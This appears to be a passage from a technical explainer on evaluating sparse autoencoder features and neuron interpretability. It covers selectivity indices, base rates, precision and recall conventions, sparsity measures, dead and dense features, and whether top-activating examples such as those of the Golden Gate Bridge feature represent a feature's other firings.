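This index depends only on the ratio of $R$ to $f$, which is 396 here, so it doesn't reflect low recall. If the feature fired on just 48 brackets and 12 other tokens, both rates would be 100 times lower, but the index would still be 0.995. The index can also be high when precision is low. The 1,200 stray firings are a fifth of all the firings, but $f$ is small because the formula divides them by 990,000 tokens. With a base rate of 1%, a feature with a precision of only 16% would have an index of 0.9.

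Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, give the extreme example of a unit that fires on ten images of cats and on nothing else. Its index is 1, but it scores only 0.11 on a second measure, the share of the most common class among the 1,000 images with the highest activations. They call this measure precision, though it differs from precision as defined above. Their test set had ten classes with 1,000 images each. After the ten cats, the other 990 places go to images with an activation of zero, and about a tenth of those will be cats by chance, which brings the total to around 11%. By the usual definitions, the unit's precision is 100% and its recall is 1%.

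The problem can also arise in training. Leavitt and Morcos added the index to a network's training objective to favour selective units. When they weighted it heavily, the index and the top-1,000 measure no longer consistently rose and fell together in one of their networks. They suggest that training had raised the index as in the cat example, by making units silent on nearly everything.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran 721,536 correctly classified photographs through AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 of those 1,487 had a single class filling more than 90% of the 60 images that activated them most strongly.

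One unit in another layer had a high index, 0.92, and 59 of its 60 strongest images showed Monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the data, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some visual property that is more common in pictures of Monarchs than elsewhere, although a reader who saw only the top images would surely call it a Monarch detector.

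The index can also be too low. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit carrying a little information about every class would get a low score. In their experiments, batch normalisation (a common training step that rescales activations) lowered the index but raised the units' mutual information with the classes, which measures how much you can learn about an image's class from a unit's activation.

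Comparing averages also misses differences in the shape of the activations. Suppose a neuron is always at 5 on sports articles, and on business articles it is at 0 half the time and at 10 the other half. Both averages are 5, so the index is 0, yet a single activation is enough to tell the two topics apart. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, therefore compare whole distributions. For $k$ concepts with activation distributions $p_1, \dots, p_k$, their separability score is

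$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, as in the example. On a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. Part of this increase may come from a rule for special cases, because any unit whose activations all belong to one concept automatically gets a score of 1. The unit that fires on ten cats would get full marks here too, and such units are likely to be more common in a sparse dictionary.

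Other scores are meant to summarize monosemanticity in one number. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, from *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), is based on how much adding or removing features changes how well a concept can be classified. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that this score and scores based on distributions both need concept labels, and proposes one that doesn't. A score that doesn't need labels can be computed for a whole dictionary, but it can't show whether a particular description is right.

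### The base-rate problem

The bracket feature has a false-alarm rate of 0.12%. Whether that is low enough depends on how rare brackets are. In the table, the feature keeps that false-alarm rate and a recall of 48%, and only the number of brackets in the million tokens changes.

| Brackets in the corpus | Hits | Stray firings | Precision | F1 | Lift | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 48,000 | 1,091 | 98% | 0.64 | 9.8 | 0.995 |
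| 10,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 80% | 0.60 | 80 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 480 | 1,211 | 28% | 0.36 | 284 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 48 | 1,212 | 3.8% | 0.07 | 381 | 0.995 |

In the last row, 96% of the feature's firings are unrelated to closing brackets, and someone who read a random sample of them would not call it a bracket feature. Yet the index is unchanged and lift is at its highest. This is the base-rate problem. When a pattern is rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits.

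Accuracy, the share of all tokens on which the feature and the label agree, is even less useful. It is 99.4% for the feature in the second row, but a feature that never fired would score 99%.

The effect was large for the Monarch unit. Gale and colleagues chose the activation threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. That threshold scored 0.82 out of 1, so it must have caught most of the Monarchs while excluding most other images. But there were 580 other images for every Monarch, and about 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Raising the threshold until only the top 60 images remained increased precision to 98% but reduced recall to 5%.

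Most patterns that interest SAE researchers are rarer than closing brackets, so a report on a feature should give the base rate along with the score, and name the corpus the base rate comes from. The same feature for closing brackets in code will have much higher precision on program files than on novels.

### One word, several formulas

"Specificity" is the most confusing term. In statistics and medicine it means the true-negative rate, the share of cases without the condition that test negative. For the bracket feature, that is 988,800 out of 990,000, or 99.9%. In papers about features, such as Bricken et al., it usually means precision, which is 80% for the bracket feature. "Sensitivity" in those papers means recall, as it does in medicine, but Tian et al. use it for the chance that a feature fires on newly generated text resembling its activating examples.

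Precision and recall can also swap places. Most people treat the feature as a detector and measure how well it finds the pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues measure how well the description predicts the feature, treating the activations as the truth and the labels as the prediction. Firings outside the pattern then count as cases the description failed to predict, so what they call recall is precision in the sense used here. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses the same convention, so its "recall errors" are neurons firing on text that has no clear connection with the description.

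Even "selectivity" has more than one formula. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it for a measure that ranks images by activation, in order to find features that distinguish kinds of *Heliconius* butterfly. The measure starts from the AUC, the chance that a random image of one kind has a higher activation than a random image of the other, with ties counting as half. It then rescales the AUC so that 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation:

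$$\text{selectivity} = 2 \times |\text{AUC} - 0.5|$$

With this formula, the bracket feature's selectivity is 0.48 instead of 0.995. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the word "selectivity" can't know which one to expect.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues ran the most detailed early test of an SAE feature against a known pattern, using a feature for Arabic script. They wanted labels for about 40 million tokens, too many for anyone to read, so they wrote a computational proxy, a formula that a program can apply to any token to estimate whether the pattern is present. This only works for patterns with a simple definition, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked features that were easy to analyse. For a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge one, a human or machine reader has to judge each passage.

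The proxy is a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

Here $s$ is a stretch of text that ends at the token in question. The ratio compares the probability of $s$ in Arabic script with its probability in the training data as a whole, so a positive value means that the text is more typical of Arabic script than of the training data. Since earlier tokens can affect the activation, the program tries stretches of different lengths and keeps the highest value.

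Estimating the probability of a passage of Arabic directly would need a model of the language. Bayes' rule gets around this, because it makes the ratio equal to

$$\frac{P(\text{Arabic script} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic script})}$$

The numerator is easy to find because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks. It is 1 if every character in the stretch comes from those blocks and $10^{-10}$ otherwise. The denominator is the base rate of 0.13%, so a stretch entirely in Arabic script scores about 6.6 (using natural logarithms), and one with any non-Arabic character scores about −16. When a token contains only part of a character, the program samples places where that fragment occurs and checks how often it belongs to Arabic script.

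At this base rate, the feature's overall precision of 81% is a lift of about 620, out of a maximum of about 770. Precision is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so the weakest activations are still strongly associated with Arabic script.

How much a feature's weak activations matter depends partly on the model. This model has a single layer, so a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. Bricken and colleagues therefore also weighted each activation by its strength, and found that most of the feature's total activation falls on Arabic text. This weighting is harder to justify in a deeper model, where a feature's effect may not be proportional to its activation.

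The true precision may be somewhat higher than 81%. The proxy treats spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic because many scripts share them, so it counts an error when the feature fires on a full stop in the middle of an Arabic paragraph. A human reader probably would not.

To include recall, Bricken and colleagues converted the proxy to yes or no at a threshold of zero and calculated its correlation with the feature's activation, which was 0.74. If the feature always fired at the same strength, that correlation and a precision of 81% would mean a recall of about 68%, but this is a rough guide because the real activations vary. Other features fire on some of the tokens this one misses. For example, the tokeniser splits the letter ث into two tokens, and the main feature fires only on the second, while a different Arabic feature fires on the first. Counting by token records the first token as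 a miss, even though the dictionary as a whole represents the letter.

### DNA, Hebrew and base64

Bricken and colleagues repeated the test on three more features. They also searched for a matching feature in a second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point. The table shows how closely each feature follows its proxy and its counterpart in the second model.

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with counterpart |
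|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The second column suggests that the base64 and Hebrew features are not erratic, although the first column makes the base64 feature look like a failure and the Hebrew one look mediocre. It would be odd for two separate models to produce such similar features if they were. The match doesn't prove that a feature's description is right, since both counterparts could respond to something the description leaves out. A low correlation with a proxy means only that the feature and the proxy disagree, and reading the cases where they disagree is the way to find out which is wrong.

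The DNA feature and its proxy disagreed mostly because of flaws in the proxy. The proxy models a DNA sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, and it uses two or more tokens at a time because a single token such as "CAT" could easily be an ordinary word. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples of disagreement. In all but two, the feature was active on text that did indicate DNA but didn't match the proxy's strict definition. One example had a space between groups of letters, as in "TGG AGT". In another, the feature fired on punctuation in the prefix "5'-", which comes just before a sequence and is a good sign that DNA will follow. There was also a case where the proxy correctly identified DNA one token before the feature fired. The correlation of 0.80 therefore probably understates how well the feature detects DNA.

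The base64 proxy has the opposite fault of accepting too much. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as text using 64 characters (the upper-case and lower-case letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/"). The proxy gives each character a probability of 1/64, so an eight-character string has a probability of $(1/64)^8$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{-15}$. This includes hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F. If the tokeniser cuts an eight-character hexadecimal string into five tokens that each make up one in 10,000 tokens of the corpus, the string's probability in ordinary text is $10^{-20}$. The base64 probability is about 360,000 times as high, so the proxy labels the string as base64. The model's dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal, so the base64 feature correctly stays at zero, but its disagreement with the proxy lowers the correlation.

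The proxy accounts for only part of the shortfall. The base64 feature also stays at zero on single digits inside real base64 strings, where another feature activates instead. Bricken and colleagues believe the shortfall comes mainly from the proxy's breadth, which seems likely, but they would need a narrower proxy to show it.

The Hebrew result is more mixed. The proxy works like the Arabic one, so it wrongly counts spaces and punctuation within Hebrew text as errors, which seems to explain many of the disagreements at high activations. But at low activations the feature fires on other languages, which is a real loss of precision. It also loses some recall to a second feature, which fires on the first part of a split Hebrew character. The value of 0.55 combines all three effects without showing how much each contributes.

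### Which measures notice a wrong description?

A good measure should score the right description higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires only on pets. Shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires on the dogs and the cat. Precision is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", since everything it fires on is an animal. Recall is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat", since it fires on every dog and every cat. Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" above every other description, giving it 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

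They turned this idea into two tests that don't need a list of narrower and broader concepts. The missing-labels test starts with the correct labels and changes each positive label to zero with probability one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels has doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad. Both changes make the description worse, so the score should go down.

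Here is what happens to the constructed bracket feature.

| Measure | Correct labels | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Lift | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Correlation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| Selectivity index | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.990 |

Removing labels at random takes away hits and misses in the same proportion, so recall stays the same. Adding labels at random hardly changes precision, because the new labels are chosen from 990,000 tokens and almost never fall on the 1,200 stray firings. F1 and correlation fall clearly in both cases, while the selectivity index barely changes.

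Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on 18 measures, using units from image and language models in eight settings. They rescaled each measure to a range of 0 to 1 and recorded how often the score fell by more than 0.001. They also ran simulations with ideal neurons, which matched a concept perfectly and were active on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A measure passed if its score fell in more than 90% of cases on every test. The table gives the results for real units, with precision and recall named as in the rest of this section.

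| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |

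Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, so it does not depend on any one threshold.

People measure precision when they check whether a feature's top examples fit a description. Its score never fell in the extra-labels test. A researcher who relies on precision can make any description less likely to score badly by making it vaguer. For example, "text" would score perfectly as a description of every feature.

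Rarity explains most of the other failures. When a concept is present on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except precision changes if extra positive labels are added. As the concept becomes rarer, accuracy and AUC change less and less. For an ideal neuron that is active on one input in 10,000, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0001, while F1 still drops by a third. SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so they fall in this range.

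AUC can also measure how well the activations predict the labels. This version fails the missing-labels test instead, meaning it doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow. The scores Kopf and colleagues reported for PRISM seem to be of this kind, so a description that covers only a fifth of what a neuron responds to could still score very well.

Random labels are a crude imitation of real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried real categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. For example, they could replace a type of dog with dogs in general. The five measures that had passed with random labels passed again. A second experiment used units with a known correct description, mostly from the final layer of image classifiers, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored each measure on how reliably it ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones,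 with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored highest (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and F1 (0.81). Precision scored only 0.67. Final-layer neurons may match single concepts unusually closely, so the exact order could differ for SAE features.

Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes them, but when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network, the measure's result in the ranking experiment fell below 0.05, while the results for the other measures didn't change. Correlation avoids this weakness because it subtracts the average first.

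All five passing measures need labels for inputs where the feature is inactive, and these labels account for most of the cost. To save money, many studies take half of their sample from the feature's strongest activations and the other half at random. Correlation fails on such samples. Its score fell in only 60% of cases with extra labels, because the high share of strong activations makes it behave like precision. Weighting each example by how common its type is in the full corpus would correct the bias without requiring more labels.

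## What does it show that a feature fires rarely?

Rare firing is only weak evidence that an SAE feature detects a specific concept. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should fire less often than a feature for a jumble of topics, but training keeps most features at zero on nearly all text, whatever they detect.

### L0 and activation density

"Sparsity" can refer to two quantities. L0 is the number of features active on a given token. A feature's activation density is the share of tokens on which it fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a low L0 "data-wise sparsity" and a low density "feature-wise sparsity", and warn that people sometimes confuse them.

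The two are linked by simple arithmetic. If the table has $N$ rows, $F$ columns and $M$ marks, then

$$\text{average } L_0 = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{average density} = \frac{M}{N F} = \frac{\text{average } L_0}{F}$$

None of this depends on what the features mean. In each of the three Claude dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, the average L0 was below 300, so the average density must be below 300 divided by the number of features. The last column repeats the calculation without the dead features, which never fired in a test sample.

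| Features in the dictionary | Average density below | Dead features | Average density of the rest below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1 in 3,500 | about 2% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 4,194,304 | 1 in 14,000 | about 35% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 33,554,432 | 1 in 112,000 | about 65% | 1 in 39,000 |

So even in the smallest dictionary, the average feature had to fire less than about once every 3,500 tokens. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out that whoever trains an SAE also chooses its L0. They set it directly in TopK designs and control it through the weight on a penalty in ReLU and JumpReLU designs. In a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 features and K set to 50, the average feature fires about once every 1,300 tokens from the first step of training, when the feature directions are still random.

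The average L0 also doesn't show how much features differ in how often they fire. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 features that each fire on one token in 1,000, and 100 features that each fire on one token in five. The rare features contribute 9.9 to the average L0 and the frequent ones contribute 20, so 1% of the features produce two thirds of all firings. If every rare feature has a clear meaning and no frequent one does, about 99% of a random sample of features will be interpretable, but only a third of firings will come from interpretable features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, warn that averaging interpretability over a uniform sample of features can mislead in this way.

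Density is more useful for ruling out descriptions. The share of tokens where a feature fires on its supposed pattern equals precision times density, and it also equals recall times the base rate. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{density}}{\text{base rate}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

If 1% of tokens are closing brackets, a supposed closing-bracket feature that fires on 5% of tokens can't have precision above 20%, and one that fires on 0.1% of tokens can't have recall above 10%. You can calculate both limits from these frequencies without reading any examples.

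### The log-density histogram

Bricken and colleagues plot the logarithm of each feature's density, because densities within one dictionary can differ by a factor of a million and an ordinary histogram would put nearly every feature in its first bar. Each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the density by ten, and the height of each bar shows how many features fall in that range. Dead features have a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so a reader has to look for their number separately.

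Many of Bricken and colleagues' histograms of how often features fire have two humps. In one example, the left hump is at about $10^{-7}$, or one token in ten million, and the right hump is at about $10^{-5}$. The right hump may itself be two, with the second at about $10^{-3}$. They report, anecdotally, that almost all the features in the right hump were interpretable and almost none of the rarer features in the left hump were.

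"Towards Monosemanticity" studies one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning that they did not fire on any of 100 million tokens. Another 292 were "ultralow density" features, which fired less than once per million tokens and had other unusual properties. Together, the two groups make up about 11% of the dictionary.

The humps can overlap when the dictionary is large and the sparsity penalty is strong. Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by plotting each feature's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. They concluded that the ultralow-density group seems to be an artefact of training the autoencoder.

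In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, Neel Nanda found that more than half of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder direction, and 95% of them fired at once on one input. They were closer to thousands of copies of one detector than to the thousands of specific detectors that their rarity would suggest. Nanda could not work out what they detected.

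The same direction appeared when he trained with other random seeds, which he took as a sign that it belongs to the model. But when he forced the autoencoder to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around a different one. So the direction may belong to the model, while the tendency to fill a dictionary with near-copies may come from training.

### Dead features

Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how much text the researchers test it on. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens, a tenth of the sample that Bricken and colleagues used. If a feature fires on average once per 10 million tokens, independently from token to token, the chance that it never fires is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, in 10 million tokens and about 1 in 22,000 in 100 million. The same feature could easily be classed as dead in one study and ultralow-density in the other. In practice, firings tend to cluster in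 a few documents, which makes a rare feature even easier to miss.

With 65% of its features dead, the largest Claude dictionary had about 11.7 million live features out of 33.6 million. It had eight times as many features as the middle-sized dictionary, but only about 4.3 times as many live ones.

Dead fractions also depend heavily on the training method. Bricken and colleagues checked four times during training for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps (about 100 million tokens). They pointed each one toward an activation vector that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. Zhang and Wang describe other remedies, such as initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and report that an OpenAI dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 had only 7% dead features. A high dead fraction is therefore mainly a sign of wasted capacity and is weak evidence of how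 many concepts the model has.

### Measures that take account of strength

Density counts an activation of 0.01 the same as an activation of 10. Neuroscientists have a graded alternative, the Treves–Rolls index. For a list of $n$ activations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ it is

$$a = \frac{(\text{mean of the } r_i)^2}{\text{mean of the } r_i^2}$$

If a feature has strength $s$ on a share $p$ of tokens and is zero on the rest, the numerator is $s^2p^2$ and the denominator is $s^2p$, so $a = p$ and the index of such an on-off feature equals its density. A low value means a few strong activations account for most of the total.

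*Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses a version that turns the scale around, so that 1 is the sparsest possible result:

$$S = \frac{1 - a}{1 - 1/n}$$

The paper calls the result lifetime sparseness when the list holds one unit's responses to many stimuli, and population sparseness when it holds many units' responses to one stimulus. In the table of features and tokens, lifetime sparseness is computed down a column and population sparseness across a row.

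Hoyer's measure looks different but uses the same ingredients. Park (2022), in *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules*, applied it to the neurons of a network that classifies handwritten digits:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i r_i \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{a}}{1 - 1/\sqrt{n}}$$

Substituting $a$ gives the second form, which shows that $H$ and $S$ always rank lists of the same length in the same order.

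Zhang and Wang propose a measure called effective sparsity. For each token, they sort the features from strongest to weakest and count how many it takes to reach 75% or 95% of the total activation. They introduced this measure because some autoencoders leave many tiny activations that inflate L0.

The table compares three lists of 100 activations. Each list could be 100 features on one token or one feature on 100 tokens.

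| Activations | Above zero | $a$ | $S$ | $H$ | Needed for 75% | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 10, the rest at 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 8 | 10 |
| Two at 10, eight at 0.5, the rest at 0 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 2 | 8 |
| Two at 10, the rest at 0.5 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 66 | 94 |

A simple count gives the same result for the first two lists, but the second is sparser by every graded measure. The third list has the same two strong activations as the second, but its faint activations elsewhere make it the least sparse of the three. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) raises this objection to the Treves–Rolls index, using a constructed example to show that weak firing to the wrong stimuli can dominate the result. The problem matters most for plain ReLU autoencoders, because they keep faint activations.

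*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six desirable properties. Only the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, had all six. Hoyer's measure failed one because its score changes when the whole list is repeated. Repeating the first list in the table once lowers $H$ from 0.76 to 0.74, but the effect is negligible with a million tokens.

Average density must equal average L0 divided by the number of features. Graded measures lack this exact link between rows and columns because each index rescales its own row or column, so the averages need not agree. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that population and lifetime sparseness are surprisingly poorly correlated for some ways of encoding images. A paper that reports "sparseness" should therefore specify whether it is population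 or lifetime sparseness.

Graded measures of sparsity also depend on the number of units. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) varied the number of units in a model of vision from 2 to 2,048. Sparsity rose with the number of units, whether measured by a simple count or by the Treves–Rolls index.

### Rare features that mix patterns

All these measures are calculated from numbers alone, without the text behind them. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. A feature that combines two rare patterns is still rare, and this one is active on about 0.01% of tokens, or one in 10,000. That is well below the upper limit of one in 3,500 for the average feature in the smallest Claude dictionary, so its density would not reveal that it is polysemantic.

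Bricken and colleagues tested whether sparsity alone makes each neuron respond to a single pattern by training language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This is the lowest nonzero L0, and it rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several patterns. They did so because mixing patterns can lower the prediction loss, as in the earlier example of a single neuron and four patterns.

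That result doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, which have a different training objective, but *Sparse but Wrong* finds a related problem in them. When L0 is too low or too high, the autoencoder mixes together concepts that tend to occur together. Making features rarer can therefore make them less specific to a single concept. A plausible reason is that an autoencoder limited to a few features per token can rebuild the vector better if a feature for one concept also carries part of another that often accompanies it.

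### Frequent features that track something real

Some SAE features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, which seems at odds with the purpose of a sparse dictionary. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens and tests whether such features are just a side effect of training.

The researchers found the directions spanned by the dense features of an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed those directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another after removing the directions spanned by an equally large set of ordinary features. The first new SAE learned almost no dense features, while the comparison SAE still learned many. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. So dense features reflect something in the model's activations, though this does not show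 that each has a clear meaning.

Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense if the model represents a quantity that always has some value, high or low. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one feature for values above a middle point and another for values below it. If the quantity is above that point half the time, each feature will fire on about half of all tokens.

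Position in the text is one such quantity. In 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the researchers compared dense directions with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the passage. Some directions closely followed one of these distances. Features for position within a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while features for position in the whole passage appeared throughout the model. A model can always use this information, for example to judge when a sentence is likely to end, so there is no reason for these features to be rare.

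Other dense features are associated with parts of speech. The researchers ran about 200,000 tokens of labelled text through the model and checked how well each token's part of speech predicted whether a feature fired. Narrow classes such as verbs were poor predictors. A broad class of content words (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers, where 0.5 is chance. The association is real, but "content word" only roughly describes those features.

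Some dense features are hard to describe from the tokens they fire on. One feature in layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens whose probability it changes most begin with R. It concerns the first letter of the next token, so the tokens it fires on may seem to have nothing in common. Other dense features, in middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text, but their apparent topic depends on the document. One pair seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another, so no single topic would describe either feature across a corpus.

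The study explains less than half of the dense features it found, and the researchers suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that training from a different random starting point recovered the same overall space of directions but not the same individual features. A dense feature may therefore come from an arbitrary way of dividing up a real space.

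### Why rare features are hard to test

If a researcher tests the Socrates and Los Angeles feature on 1,000 random tokens, the chance that it fires on none of them is $(1 - 0.0001)^{1000}$, or about 90%. When that happens, a description that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score, as does any other description that predicts no firing on those tokens. A 95% chance of seeing at least one firing would require about 30,000 tokens. Zhang and Wang point out that a feature that fires almost all the time has the reverse problem, because the sample has no inactive tokens that could reveal false positives.

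Researchers can add passages where the feature is known to fire and then weight each example by how common its type is in the corpus. Bricken and colleagues tried this and found that it brings back the original problem. Their features typically fire on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million. For a feature that fires on one token in 100,000, a random example gets a weight of 1 and an activating example gets at most 0.00001, so nearly the whole score depends on text where the feature does not fire. A description can score well by almost always predicting zero, while one that captures the pattern but predicts a few activations that do not occur scores badly.

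Rarity also distorts the list of top examples. If a feature fires a million times in a corpus, its top 20 examples are the strongest 0.002% of its firings. If it fires 40 times, they are the strongest half, and probably include some weak, confusing ones. A rare feature can therefore have a messier list than a frequent one even when both are equally selective.

### What frequency cutoffs remove

Researchers often leave out very rare features because these are hard to test. Bricken and colleagues excluded their dead and ultralow-density features from further analysis.

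Filtering features by activation strength can also remove rare ones, because a feature that seldom fires has fewer chances to reach a high value. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) kept only features whose strongest activation in the test corpus passed a threshold. To get 250 of them, the researchers sampled 300 features for the small model Pythia-160M but 2,000 for the larger Apertus-8B, so the Apertus results cover roughly one in eight of the sampled features. Zeng and colleagues calculated interpretability scores from 100 features per method, drawn from those that had passed their filter.

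Zhang and Wang test only features that fire in at least 80 sequences, so that there are enough examples both to write a description and to test it. They typically scan 50 batches of 32 sequences, each 16 tokens long, for a total of 25,600 tokens. A feature therefore needs a density of at least 0.3%, or one token in 320. The Socrates and Los Angeles feature would fire only two or three times in that much text, so it would not be tested. In a dictionary of 65,536 features with an L0 of 50, even a feature of average density would fall below this threshold.

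These cutoffs are often reasonable, since a description can't be tested on two firings and many ultralow-density features may be artefacts. But a claim such as "most features are interpretable" covers only the features that passed, so a study should report how many it removed. The missing features could matter, since Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer features as they enlarged their dictionaries, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests that large models may have an enormous number of rare features that current methods can't yet extract.

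## Do the strongest examples represent the rest?

A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 will fire about 40,000 times in 40 million tokens. Its top 20 examples are the strongest 0.05% of those firings. These examples are a good guide to ordinary firings only if weak and strong firings have the same cause, which is not the case for many features and neurons.

A list of top examples can miss a pattern completely. Bricken and colleagues looked for Arabic script in the top 20 examples of all 512 neurons in their layer and found it in one of roughly 10,000 passages. The layer does carry information about Arabic, because their Arabic-script feature is a direction in that layer with sizeable weights on 27 neurons. But Arabic text almost never produces a neuron's highest values, so it rarely appears in the lists.

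### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature got its name from its strongest examples. To test whether the name fit activations of all strengths, Templeton and colleagues collected roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, score each one from 0 to 3.

| Score | How the description relates to the text |
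|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Claude rated the passages that strongly activate the feature as highly consistent with its description, and nearly all of them refer to the Golden Gate Bridge. Passages that activate it more weakly include mentions of other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere, and Claude's ratings fell as activation weakened. Ratings also fell this way for features representing brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Templeton and colleagues chose all four features because they were easy to describe, so a typical feature may match its description less closely.

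*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same graphs. It points out that at the median activation, the score means "irrelevant". The feature's name fits only at very high activations, which the post roughly estimates by eye from a graph to be under 10% of all activations.

The median score is damaging because the rubric is lenient. A passage about Alcatraz, another San Francisco landmark, should score at least 1 because it is vaguely related to the bridge. So if the typical firing scores 0, most of the weak firings must be on text that Claude rated as unrelated to the bridge, and related landmarks can't be the main explanation for them.

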